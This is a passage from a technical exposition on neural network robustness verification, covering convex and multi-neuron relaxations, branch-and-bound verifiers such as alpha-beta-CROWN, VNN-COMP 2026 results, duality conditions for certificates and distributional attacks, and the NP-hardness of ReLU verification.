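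The table shows some of the results for MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an adversary can make it misclassify. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and a certification method gives an upper bound. Exact search was limited to an hour per problem and did not always finish, so some entries are ranges.

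| Training and radius | Attack | Exact search | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast approximation of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Linear relaxation, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

On the first two networks, solving the relaxation to optimality certified about ten percentage points more images than the fast approximation did, but exact search certified many more still, even with a time limit. On the third network, training had already made the relaxation nearly tight, so better optimisation could add little.

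Salman and colleagues also compared the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded with the largest radius they could certify. The attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius on MNIST for networks without certified training, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. These figures come from only ten images per dataset, and part of each gap may reflect weak attacks rather than weak certificates.

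They list three causes of the gap. The relaxation drops the dependencies between units in the same layer, loose ranges in early layers make later ranges looser, and each unstable unit adds its own error. They suggest branch and bound to address the third cause. Describing several units together addresses the first.

### Relaxing several neurons together

In the two-unit network, the hidden outputs always satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, because |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is at most 2 on the box. Adding this one inequality to the linear programme raises its bound from −0.5 to the exact value, 0.5. A relaxation that uses such joint inequalities is called a multi-neuron relaxation. With enough of these inequalities, it is exact for any network with one hidden layer, although there may be too many to list.

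Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether unlimited joint inequalities would make a relaxation exact for deeper networks. They considered the strongest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex hull of each layer's input-output pairs over all inputs that the previous layers' constraints allow. They proved that even this relaxation is inexact, and that its error can be arbitrarily large on any attack set that is a polytope with more than one point.

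Their construction needs only one input. With a convenient choice of constants, it gives the margin

g(x) = 2|x| + 2|ReLU(x) − ½| − ½ on [−1, 1].

The first hidden layer computes x + 1 and ReLU(x), and the second computes the absolute values from these two numbers. The true minimum is ½, attained at every x from 0 to ½, so the model is robust.

At the ends of the interval, x = −1 and x = 1, the first hidden layer holds (0, 0) and (2, 1) respectively. No input produces their midpoint, (1, ½), because a first entry of 1 requires x = 0, which makes the second entry 0. But every convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, so the relaxation has to allow it.

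The constraints on the second layer involve only the hidden values, not the inputs that produce them. They must allow the correct output for every combination of hidden values that is still allowed, and at (1, ½) that output is −½. The relaxation therefore returns a minimum of −½, while the model's true minimum is ½. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large enough constant makes this error as large as we like.

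The loss comes from averaging partway through the network. Both runs end with a margin of 2.5, so an average of complete runs would also have a margin of 2.5. The layer-by-layer relaxation instead averages the hidden values and then computes a new output from that average. The completely positive programme avoids this error because its feasible matrices are averages of complete runs.

### Relaxing several layers together

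A relaxation can also describe several consecutive layers jointly. If it covers all L layers, it takes the convex hull of the whole network's graph and is exact, though no one has a practical way to compute that hull. Mao and colleagues show that covering any fixed fraction of the layers, even 99%, is not enough for exactness.

They separate the two halves of the example with layers that only copy their inputs. With enough of these layers, no group of consecutive layers that the relaxation treats jointly spans both halves, so the relaxation still doesn't exclude the midpoint. Removing the copy layers would undo this, so the theorem limits what such a relaxation can guarantee for every network as written. It doesn't predict the gap on a typical network.

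Mao and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean and extended the results to other common activation functions, such as the sigmoid. Their theorem rules out exactness for relaxations that divide the network into shorter groups of layers and pass only a convex set of values from one group to the next. They call this limit a universal convex barrier and conclude that it essentially rules out complete verifiers based on convex relaxation alone. That conclusion is too broad, because the completely positive programme and the convex hull of the whole graph are both convex and exact for general ReLU networks. Semidefinite relaxations that use one matrix for the whole network also fall outside the theorem, although they have gaps for other reasons.

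### Rewriting the network or dividing the attack set

The relaxation's error depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. Mao and colleagues use this to restore exactness. Let m and M be the true minimum and maximum of a network's output y on the attack set, and append two more units that compute

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M).

This clips y to the interval from m to M, which doesn't change the function on the attack set because y always stays within that interval there. The difference between the two new ReLU terms always lies between 0 and M − m, and a joint relaxation of the two units includes both limits as linear inequalities. The bounds on the clipped output are therefore exact, however loose the bounds on y were.

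This is circular as a certification method because it requires knowing m, which is the solution to the problem. Clipping at a guess above the true minimum would change the function, so the certificate would hold only for the clipped network. The theorem is more useful for deciding which networks to build. Every continuous piecewise affine function has some network that a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, so requiring exact bounds of this kind would not restrict which functions a model can represent.

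Single-neuron relaxations do impose such a restriction. Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 result of Baader and colleagues that no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs has exact triangle bounds. For example, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and on [0, 1]² the triangle relaxation of this expression gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the maximum is 1. A relaxation that relates the ReLU output to x₂ as well as to x₁ − x₂ includes the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives exactly 1. Nesting this construction extends it to any number of inputs.

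The other route leaves the network unchanged and divides the attack set into convex pieces. If a piece's image is still convex after every layer, averaging its hidden values gives only values the network can reach, so the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on that piece. In the one-input example, the path of hidden values runs straight from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then straight to (2, 1). Cutting the input range at x = 0 separates these two segments, and the relaxation then returns the true minimum of ½ on both pieces.

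Tighter relaxations need fewer cases. For the maximum of d inputs, written in the nested form above, Mao and colleagues show that splitting on units with a single-neuron relaxation produces 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases, while the multi-neuron relaxation needs no split. Their comparison assumes that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every unit is stable. A verifier that needs only a nonnegative bound can stop much sooner, as in the case z₁ ≤ 0 of the two-unit network. Each multi-neuron bound also takes longer to compute, so having fewer cases may not reduce the total time.

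### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns case splitting into a complete verifier. It keeps a list of unresolved cases, starting with the original problem. At each step it takes a case and computes a lower bound with a relaxation. If the bound is nonnegative, it closes the case. If it finds an attack, it stops, because the model is not robust. Otherwise it picks an unstable unit and splits the case in two, one where the unit's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero.

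The search must end because each split fixes the sign of one more unit. Once all the signs are fixed, the network is affine on the remaining region, so a linear programme finds its minimum exactly. With k unstable units, however, the search may have to examine 2ᵏ final cases. This approach gives an exact answer on every ReLU network, without special training or architecture, but its running time has no polynomial bound.

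In practice, what the verifier can certify then depends on the time limit. If time runs out, the cases closed so far don't certify the model, since an attack could lie in any of the remaining ones. The lowest bound among all cases is still a valid lower bound on p*, but it may be no better than the bound before the first split.

With a good relaxation, the verifier can settle cases after only a few splits, but it may still have to bound thousands of them, so speed matters as much as precision. Solving a linear programme for each case is usually too slow for large networks.

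### How α,β-CROWN bounds and splits

The leading verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Its developers describe it in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It uses bound propagation, which SDP-CROWN also builds on, instead of a linear programming solver.

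Bound propagation works backwards from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. It replaces each unstable unit with a single line, using the upper side of the triangle if the unit's coefficient is negative and a line y = αz below the graph, with α between 0 and 1, if it is positive. This gives a linear function of the previous layer. Repeating the substitution back to the input gives a lower bound a·x + b, whose minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x̄ is a·x̄ + b − ε‖a‖₁.

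For the two-unit network, this gives

2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x₁,

which is at least −0.5 on the box. The bound equals that of the linear programme but takes only a few additions and multiplications. On other networks it can be worse, because it commits to one lower line per unit while the triangle has two lower sides.

The α in α,β-CROWN refers to the slopes of these lower lines. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 on [−1, 1] equals |x|/2 and has minimum 0. With a lower line of slope α, the bound is the minimum of (α − ½)x, which is −|α − ½|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives −½, while a slope of ½ gives the exact minimum. The verifier improves the slopes by gradient ascent, which it can stop at any time because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Even the best slopes cannot overcome the single-neuron barrier, which limits the triangle relaxation too.

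The letter β refers to Lagrange multipliers for the splits, one for each split unit, which the verifier optimises along with the slopes. In the case x ≥ 0, the same function is x/2. Bound propagation minimises over the whole interval [−1, 1], so it would return −½, at x = −1, which this case excludes. Subtracting βx with β ≥ 0 never raises the function where x ≥ 0, so the minimum of x/2 − βx over the interval is still a valid lower bound for this case. Setting β = ½ raises that bound from −½ to 0.

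All of this runs on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once. The verifier also adds cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that can involve several units, so it already uses multi-neuron constraints inside branch and bound, as Mao and colleagues recommend. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver along with tight ranges for the hidden units.

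### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first in the main track. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

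Vibecheck, which two developers built over two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, solved nearly as many, with 3,108. It also combines bound propagation with branch and bound. PyRAT came next with 2,679. It splits on inputs in smaller problems and on units in larger ones.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
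|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 84.4% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
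| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every verification problem for it. Some of those problems let the adversary change only one pixel, which leaves most units stable. The transformers contain operations other than ReLU that are harder to bound.

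The solved shares are also not certified accuracies, because the organisers of several benchmarks had removed images that were easy to certify. For the transformers, they had also removed most images with a known attack. With few counterexamples left, that benchmark may fail to expose an unsound verifier. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this benchmark alone cannot show whether they are all correct.

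The results of SuperSimple, an entrant that never splits, give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for an attack and then tries bound propagation with optimised slopes. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On a malware benchmark the two were almost equal, with 120 and 121 proofs, but on the collision-avoidance networks SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. Part of the overall difference arises because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and is deliberately basic.

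Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, reverses the rewriting idea of Mao and colleagues. It turns stable units into unstable ones without changing the network's function, which makes the same property harder to prove. SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 properties that hold on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN proved all 96.

The competition also included two-level lattice networks, for which Ferlez and colleagues designed their fast special-purpose method. α,β-CROWN and several other general verifiers solved all 32 problems, with about ten minutes allowed for each. But these networks have only two inputs, so the result gives little evidence about lattice networks with many inputs.

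A certificate from the min-max programme consists of one affine function per convex piece. A branch-and-bound certificate is harder to check because it has a bound to verify for every final case. The competition required evidence for counterexamples but not for proofs. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Such proofs would be useful given the competition's results, in which the organisers recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN.

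### Robustly trained networks that still time out

Training a network for robustness usually makes it easier to certify, but some problems still need long searches. For a new benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a recent certified-training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN did not finish 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%. The competition benchmark used 60 of these problems, chosen to include many hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 within the competition's shorter time limit.

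So many searches can time out that it is unclear which of two models is more robust. For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of images on the standard network and timed out on 6.6%. On a wider version, it certified 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one.

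## What boundedness, Slater points and nonredundancy each contribute

Anderson and colleagues call the three conditions behind their min-max certificates mild: a bounded attack set, a Slater point for the dual programme and nonredundant convex pieces. Ordinary certification doesn't need nonredundancy, and the dual Slater point doesn't have to be assumed separately because any nonempty bounded attack set guarantees it. Boundedness matters because without it the dual of a convex programme can give a bound far below p*. It matters more when the adversary chooses a distribution of inputs, because a worst-case distribution may not exist if the attack set is unbounded.

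### Loosening a constraint

One way to see when duality fails is to loosen a constraint slightly and watch the optimal value. Let v(u) be the smallest value of g(x) subject to f(x) ≤ u, so that v(0) is the value we want. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the dual function defined in the first section equals

d(λ) = inf over u of [ v(u) + λu ].

The line d(λ) − λu therefore never rises above the graph of v, and it crosses the vertical axis u = 0 at height d(λ). The dual value is the greatest height at which such a line can cross this axis.

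*Perturbation Duality for Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chen, Roth and Royset, 2026) builds on two classical facts about v. The dual value equals v(0) exactly when v does not suddenly drop as u moves away from 0. Some multiplier attains that value exactly when a line of finite slope touches the graph of v at u = 0 and never goes above it.

A single model shows all the possible outcomes. Let the margin be ReLU(1 − x) and let the attack set allow only x = 0, so p* = 1. The table lists five descriptions of this set, two of which use an extra variable y that has no effect on the margin.

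| Constraints | Slater point | v(u) for small u > 0 | Dual value | Smallest multiplier attaining it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | yes | 1 − u | 1 | 1 |
| ‖x‖ ≤ 0 | no | 1 − u | 1 | 1 |
| x² ≤ 0 | no | 1 − √u | 1 | none |
| x²/y ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ y ≤ M | no | 1 − √(Mu) | 1 | none |
| x²/y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows the effect of writing {0} as x² ≤ 0, which has no Slater point, instead of x = 0. With x² ≤ 0, the graph of v falls vertically at u = 0, so no line of finite slope can touch it there from below. The dual function is d(λ) = 1 − 1/(4λ) for λ ≥ ½, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A bound of 0.99 requires a multiplier of 25, and a bound of 0.999 requires 250. Every such bound is valid, but a solver that maximizes the bound will push the multiplier towards infinity.

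A Slater point is sufficient but not necessary for an attained multiplier. For example, the constraint ‖x‖ ≤ 0 also has no Slater point, yet the multiplier 1 attains the exact value.

### A gap that comes from the description

The problem in the last row of the table has a true duality gap. We define x²/y as 0 at the origin and infinity at all other points with y ≤ 0, which makes it a closed convex function. Zhen and colleagues give this example, adapted from a textbook exercise, with the objective e⁻ˣ. Replacing the objective with ReLU(1 − x) turns it into a certification problem.

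Every feasible point has x = 0, so the margin is 1. If we loosen the constraint to x²/y ≤ u for any u > 0, the input x = 1 becomes feasible as soon as y ≥ 1/u, and its margin is 0. The optimal value therefore drops from 1 to 0 however little we loosen the constraint. The dual function also gives 0 instead of 1. For any multiplier λ, the choice x = 1 makes the ReLU term zero, and a large enough y makes λx²/y as small as we like, so d(λ) = 0.

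Subtracting ½ from the margin leaves the model robust, with p* = ½, but lowers the best dual bound to −½, so no multiplier can certify its robustness.

In this example, the input x is confined to a single point and only y is unbounded. Lifted descriptions often include auxiliary variables like y, so bounding the inputs may not be enough. Adding the constraint y ≤ M closes the gap, because v(u) becomes 1 − √(Mu), which is continuous at 0. But the dual function is then 1 − M/(4λ) for large λ, so no finite multiplier attains the exact value. With M = 100, a bound of 0.99 requires a multiplier of 2,500.

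Zhen and colleagues stress that the gap comes from how the problem is written, not from the problem itself. Every feasible point has x = 0, and if we write that constraint instead, the new dual is exact. Simplifying a programme before forming its dual can therefore change the certificate without changing p*.

### What the duality theorems guarantee

The main theorem of Zhen and colleagues compares the problem over measures with the finite programme and its dual, and it allows moment constraints E[h(x)] ≤ ρ with h convex. (They state it for the mirror image, in which the adversary maximises a loss.) It offers two sets of conditions:

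- If the finite programme has a Slater point at which every weight λᵢ is positive, all three problems have the same value and the dual has an optimal solution.
- If the dual has a Slater point and X is bounded, all three problems have the same value and the finite programme has an optimal solution. Its atoms form a worst-case distribution.

A Slater point of the finite programme thus guarantees an exact certificate, and a Slater point of the dual, together with boundedness, guarantees an exact attack.

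If we assume only that the finite programme has a Slater point, a worst-case distribution may not exist, but some distributions come arbitrarily close to the worst case. Zhen and colleagues show how to convert any solution of the finite programme that is within δ of the optimum into a distribution with m atoms that is within 2δ. A solution may give some piece zero weight λᵢ but a nonzero scaled input xᵢ, which leaves the atom xᵢ/λᵢ undefined. Mixing in a small share of the Slater point makes every weight positive, and a small enough share raises the objective by at most another δ.

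Common attack sets satisfy both sets of conditions. For a norm ball of radius ε > 0 around x̄, every nonlinear inequality holds strictly if each piece has weight 1/m, each scaled input is x̄/m and the ηᵢ are large. For a polytope, any of its points can replace x̄, since the constraints are linear and may hold with equality. The exact certificate and the exact attack therefore both exist in these cases, provided the dual also has a Slater point.

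### Why a bounded attack set supplies the dual Slater point

Anderson and colleagues suggest testing numerically whether the dual has a Slater point by solving it again with a small number added to each nonlinear constraint. The test is unnecessary when the attack set is nonempty and bounded. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2023) prove in *Electronic Companion* that the dual of a convex minimisation problem has a Slater point whenever the problem's feasible set is nonempty and bounded.

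The proof constructs the point as the average of two others. The first lies strictly inside the domain of the dual objective, but its dual vectors need not sum to zero, so they have some sum w. To find the second, the proof adds the linear term w·x to the original objective. Because the feasible set is bounded, the new problem has a finite value and its dual is feasible, which provides dual vectors that sum to −w. The average of the two points therefore has dual vectors that sum to zero, and it lies strictly inside the domain because the first point does.

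Applying this result to the minimisation of each convex piece over X, and then choosing α larger than all m values of the left-hand side, gives a Slater point for the whole min-max dual. For a norm ball we can write one down directly. The dual constraints for piece i are

gᵢ*(yᵢ) + zᵢ·x̄ + εβᵢ ≤ α, ‖zᵢ‖∗ ≤ βᵢ and yᵢ + zᵢ = 0.

We get a Slater point by setting yᵢ to the average of the slopes aᵢⱼ, zᵢ = −yᵢ and βᵢ = ‖yᵢ‖∗ + 1, and choosing α large enough. In the earlier example min(|x + 1|, |x − 1|) on [−2, 2], the slopes of each piece are 1 and −1, so yᵢ = zᵢ = 0 and βᵢ = 1. The left-hand side of the inequality is then 2, so α = 3 satisfies it strictly. A Slater point doesn't have to give a good bound, and this one shows only that the margin is at least −3, when its true minimum is 0.

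The finite programme itself needs no duality theory. A short argument, which Anderson and colleagues do not use, shows that its value is p* on any nonempty, closed and bounded convex set. Take any feasible solution. Where λᵢ > 0, the atom xᵢ/λᵢ lies in X, so

ηᵢ ≥ λᵢgᵢ(xᵢ/λᵢ) ≥ λᵢp*.

When λᵢ = 0, the constraints on xᵢ make it a direction in which one can move indefinitely without leaving X. If X is bounded, xᵢ must be 0, and then ηᵢ ≥ 0. Adding up the pieces gives a total of at least p*, and putting all the weight on a worst-case input attains p*.

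The finite programme still has the correct value when X is unbounded. In that case, a piece with zero weight adds at least maxⱼ aᵢⱼ·xᵢ to the objective, which is the rate at which gᵢ eventually changes in the direction xᵢ. If this rate is negative, gᵢ falls without limit on X, so p* = −∞ and the programme correctly returns −∞. Otherwise, the piece's contribution is nonnegative and the earlier argument still applies.

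For min-max models without moment constraints, the finite programme has the right value whether or not the attack set is bounded. Boundedness ensures that the dual certificate is also exact and that a worst-case attack exists, and without it either can fail. The x²/y example is a min-max function with a single convex piece on an unbounded set, and its finite programme correctly returns 1 while the dual returns 0. If the margin is x and the attack set consists of the points with x > 0 and xy ≥ 1, the infimum is 0, but no input attains it because every allowed x is positive.

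### Redundant affine parts

Anderson and colleagues use nonredundancy when computing the conjugate gᵢ*. They split the inputs according to which affine part of gᵢ is largest, which gives one linear programme per part. They need each programme to have a feasible point to apply duality, but a redundant part is never the largest, so its programme has none.

The formula for the conjugate in the earlier table, a minimum over weighted averages of the affine parts, avoids the split. It comes from a single linear programme that maximises y·x − t subject to aᵢⱼ·x + bᵢⱼ ≤ t for all j. This programme is always feasible because t can be as large as needed, so the formula does not require each part to attain the maximum somewhere.

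For example, |x| equals max(x, −x, −1), where the part −1 is redundant. At y = 0, the formula requires equal weights on x and −x, and the quantity to minimise equals the weight θ₃ on the redundant part. The minimum, attained at θ₃ = 0, is 0, which is the correct value of the conjugate of |x| at 0. The redundant part adds one variable to the dual and one inequality to the finite programme, but it doesn't change the value of either.

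The longer condition of Anderson and colleagues also remains valid when some parts are redundant. If y is a weighted average of the slopes, the same weights give a feasible point for the dual of every part's linear programme. When a part is redundant, its own programme is infeasible while its dual is feasible, so the dual objective is unbounded below and must fall below the threshold the theorem requires. Removing redundant parts therefore only shrinks the programme, and doing so requires solving one linear feasibility problem per part.

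A different kind of redundancy, in which a whole piece never attains the minimum, can loosen the simple Lipschitz bound from Anderson's dissertation. For example, min(|x|, 10|x| + 5) equals |x| because the second piece is always larger. Each piece satisfies nonredundancy on its own, but the largest slope among the affine parts is 10, ten times the true Lipschitz constant.

### Strong duality where Slater's condition fails

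The row ‖x‖ ≤ 0 in the table shows that a problem can have a finite multiplier without a Slater point, and the same reasoning covers many other such problems. If no point satisfies the constraint strictly, v(u) is infinite for every negative u, so only positive values of u matter. Suppose that loosening the constraint by u lowers the value by at most Cu for some constant C, so that v(u) ≥ v(0) − Cu. Then v(u) + Cu is never below v(0), and the multiplier C attains the exact value. The same kind of bound guarantees finite multipliers when there are several constraints.

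Salman and colleagues proved strong duality for a problem of this type, the layer-by-layer relaxation behind their single-neuron barrier. The relaxation confines each unit's output between a convex lower curve and a concave upper curve. If a unit's input can take only one value, the two curves meet there and no output lies strictly between them, so a Slater point may not exist. Their theorem instead requires the two curves to have finite Lipschitz constants.

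This suffices because we can repair, one layer at a time, a solution that slightly violates the constraints. We keep the input fixed and move each first-layer output back between its two curves, a step no larger than the violation. This changes the next layer's inputs by at most a constant times the violation, and since the curves are Lipschitz, the permitted outputs there shift proportionally. After we repair the last layer, the margin has changed by at most C times the violation, where C is finite but may be very large for a deep network.

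For ReLU units with triangle relaxations, all the constraints are linear and strong duality holds without the theorem, so the theorem matters for curved activations such as the sigmoid. Strong duality also means that the barrier applies to verifiers that work with the dual, because the best bound they can reach equals that of the primal relaxation.

### Distributional attacks

Attainment becomes a practical question when the adversary may distribute a limited amount of perturbation over many inputs. Zhen and colleagues model this with optimal transport. The adversary starts from a known distribution, such as equal weights on a set of test inputs, and moves probability mass to new positions. Each unit of mass has a transport cost, such as the distance it moves, and the average cost must stay within a fixed limit. The adversary tries to maximise the average of a loss, which we can think of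 as the negative of the margin.

Suppose that all the mass starts at 0, the loss is ReLU(z − 1), the cost is the distance moved and the budget is 0.1. Moving everything by 0.1 achieves nothing, because the loss is zero up to z = 1. It is better to move a small share w of the mass a long way, to z = 0.1/w. This uses the whole budget and gives an average loss of

w(0.1/w − 1) = 0.1 − w.

The loss approaches 0.1 as the share shrinks, so the supremum is at least 0.1. It cannot be larger, because ReLU(z − 1) ≤ |z| and the average of |z| is at most 0.1. No distribution attains it, because ReLU(z − 1) = |z| only at z = 0, and leaving all the mass there gives a loss of zero.

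Limiting the positions or charging more for long moves restores a worst case.

| Cost and allowed positions | Largest average loss | Worst-case distribution | Best multiplier β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, whole line | 0.1 | none | 1 |
| Distance, [−10, 10] | 0.09 | 1% of the mass at 10 | 0.9 |
| Squared distance, whole line | 0.025 | 2.5% of the mass at 2 | 0.25 |

The last column contains the certificates. In each case the loss at every allowed position is at most β times the cost of moving there, so the average loss is at most β times the budget. With squared distance, for example, the inequality z − 1 ≤ z²/4 holds because (z − 2)² is never negative.

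The finite programme has an optimal solution in all three cases, even where no worst-case distribution exists. Zhen and colleagues prove that an optimal solution always exists when the transport cost is zero only for mass that stays in place. The loss in the example is the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z − 1. On the whole line, the optimal solution gives the constant piece all the weight and the sloping piece zero weight with a displacement of 0.1. A nonzero displacement with zero weight represents a vanishing share of the mass moving infinitely far.

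They also show how to turn such a solution into a sequence of actual distributions. In the example, the n-th distribution moves a share 1/n of the mass to 0.1n, for an average loss of 0.1 − 1/n. With n = 10,000, one ten-thousandth of the mass sits at 1,000 and the average loss is 0.0999. One optimal solution of the programme gives the whole sequence, whereas general moment constraints may require solving the programme again at each level of accuracy.

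If the cost grows faster than linearly with distance, a zero weight with a nonzero displacement would have infinite cost, so the escape is impossible and a worst-case distribution always exists. Only the growth at long range matters. Zhen and colleagues suggest the Huber cost for data with measurement noise. It is quadratic for short moves, which keeps their cost low, and linear for long ones. If it equals z²/2 up to z = 1 and z − ½ beyond, the example again has a supremum of 0.1 that no distribution attains.

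A certificate needs only an upper bound, so an unattained supremum does not weaken it. It still affects the search for attacks, because distributions that approach the supremum put a tiny mass on extremely distant inputs. For images, adding the limits on pixel values to the programme removes this problem by bounding the set of positions.

Anderson and colleagues assume a bounded attack set, so the moment constraints they propose for distributional attacks do not create this difficulty. On a closed and bounded set, a continuous loss has a finite maximum and a convex h has a finite minimum, which is enough to construct the dual Slater point. If some distribution meets the moment constraints, the primal and dual values agree and a worst-case distribution exists. Only the multiplier can fail to exist, and this happens when the budget leaves no slack. For instance, if the margin is 1 − x on [0,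 1] and the budget is E[x²] ≤ 0, then v(u) = 1 − √u, as in the table above.

Ordinary certification is a limiting case of the transport model. If the cost is zero for moves of length at most ε and infinite for longer ones, the adversary can perturb every input by up to ε but cannot transfer unused budget from one input to another. The worst-case average loss then equals the average of the worst-case losses at each input.

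### Replacing compactness

The spaces so far have been finite-dimensional, and the starting distributions have had finitely many atoms. Chen and colleagues study a model, introduced by Blanchet and colleagues in 2025, that has neither restriction. Its adversary can move samples and change their weights. A sample that starts at V̂ moves to V and receives a weight W, and the average weight at each starting point must be 1 (or another prescribed value). The model includes transport budgets as well as φ-divergences, which measure how much a distribution's likelihoods have changed.

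The dual needs a separate multiplier for the weight constraint at each starting point, and these multipliers form a function ψ. Blanchet and colleagues proved that the primal and dual values are equal when the space of positions and weights is compact, and they conjectured that the result fails without compactness.

Chen and colleagues confirm this with an example. Suppose points cannot be moved but can be reweighted without penalty, and the loss is v(w − 1), where v is the starting point and w is the weight. The average weight at each starting point is 1, so the average loss is always 0. The function ψ(v) = v would prove this in the dual because it cancels the loss exactly, but the dual allows only bounded functions. If the starting points have no upper limit, every bounded ψ is smaller than v on some set of starting points with positive probability. Because ψ replaces the weight constraint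 in the dual, the adversary can put ever larger weights on that set and drive the dual value to +∞, even though the true value is 0.

Conditions other than compactness can also prevent such failures. Chen and colleagues prove that the values agree, with bounded multipliers, if the loss is bounded above, the cost is bounded below, a technical condition that standard spaces satisfy holds, and the adversary's available plans meet two requirements. First, some plan must satisfy the weight constraints and cost strictly less than the budget. Second, there must be plans within the budget whose average weights are too high by at least a fixed amount b at every starting point, and others whose average weights are too low by at least b.

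The proof is a repair argument like the one above for networks. It starts with a plan that is nearly optimal for slightly loosened constraints. Mixing in a little of the low-cost plan brings the cost back under the budget. Then, at each starting point separately, mixing in a little of a plan with higher or lower weights restores the correct average. Smaller violations need less mixing, so the optimal value cannot jump when the constraints are loosened slightly.

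The conditions of Chen and colleagues are weaker than Slater's condition, which in its usual infinite-dimensional form requires the problem to stay feasible under every sufficiently small change to the constraints. Suppose that weights cannot be negative and that the starting points follow a normal distribution. Lowering the required average weight from 1 to −1 for starting points between r and r + 1 makes the problem infeasible. For large r, hardly any starting points lie in that interval, so the average size of this change can be as small as we like. Slater's condition therefore fails, although the conditions of Chen and colleagues can still hold.

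In some problems, the true and dual values agree only if weights can lie both above and below the required average. Suppose weights range from 0 to 1 and must average 1, so every weight must equal 1. Let the loss be 0 at weight 1 and 1 at every smaller weight. The true value is then 0, but the dual value is 1, because a weight just below 1 has a loss of 1 and barely violates the constraint. If weights slightly above 1 are also allowed, the adversary can balance many weights just below 1 against a few above it, which raises the true value to 1 and closes the gap.

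Under further assumptions, including bounded weights and semicontinuity of the loss and cost, the adversary's problem inside the dual splits into a separate maximisation for each starting sample, which makes the dual much easier to compute.

Equal values again do not guarantee that a solution exists. In one example from Blanchet and colleagues, the starting points v are uniform on (0, 1], each weight is 0 or 2, and the loss is −1/√v for weight 0 and zero for weight 2. The average weight must be 1, so both weights have probability ½ at every v and the value is −1. The only optimal multiplier is 1/(2√v), which is unbounded near v = 0, so bounded multipliers approach the exact value but never reach it. Compactness does not always prevent this problem. In another of their examples, the space is compact but the optimal multiplier is discontinuous, so the continuous multipliers they allow can only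 approximate it.

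## Where the computational hardness goes

Certifying general ReLU networks is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, every exact reformulation must be too large or too hard to solve for some networks. A relaxation can be small and easy to solve, but then it must leave a gap on some networks.

### Encoding 3-SAT in a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Searching for an attack is one such problem. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

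Each variable becomes an input x_k between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. A literal has the value x_k or 1 − x_k. For a clause whose literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the unit ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 if at least one is true.

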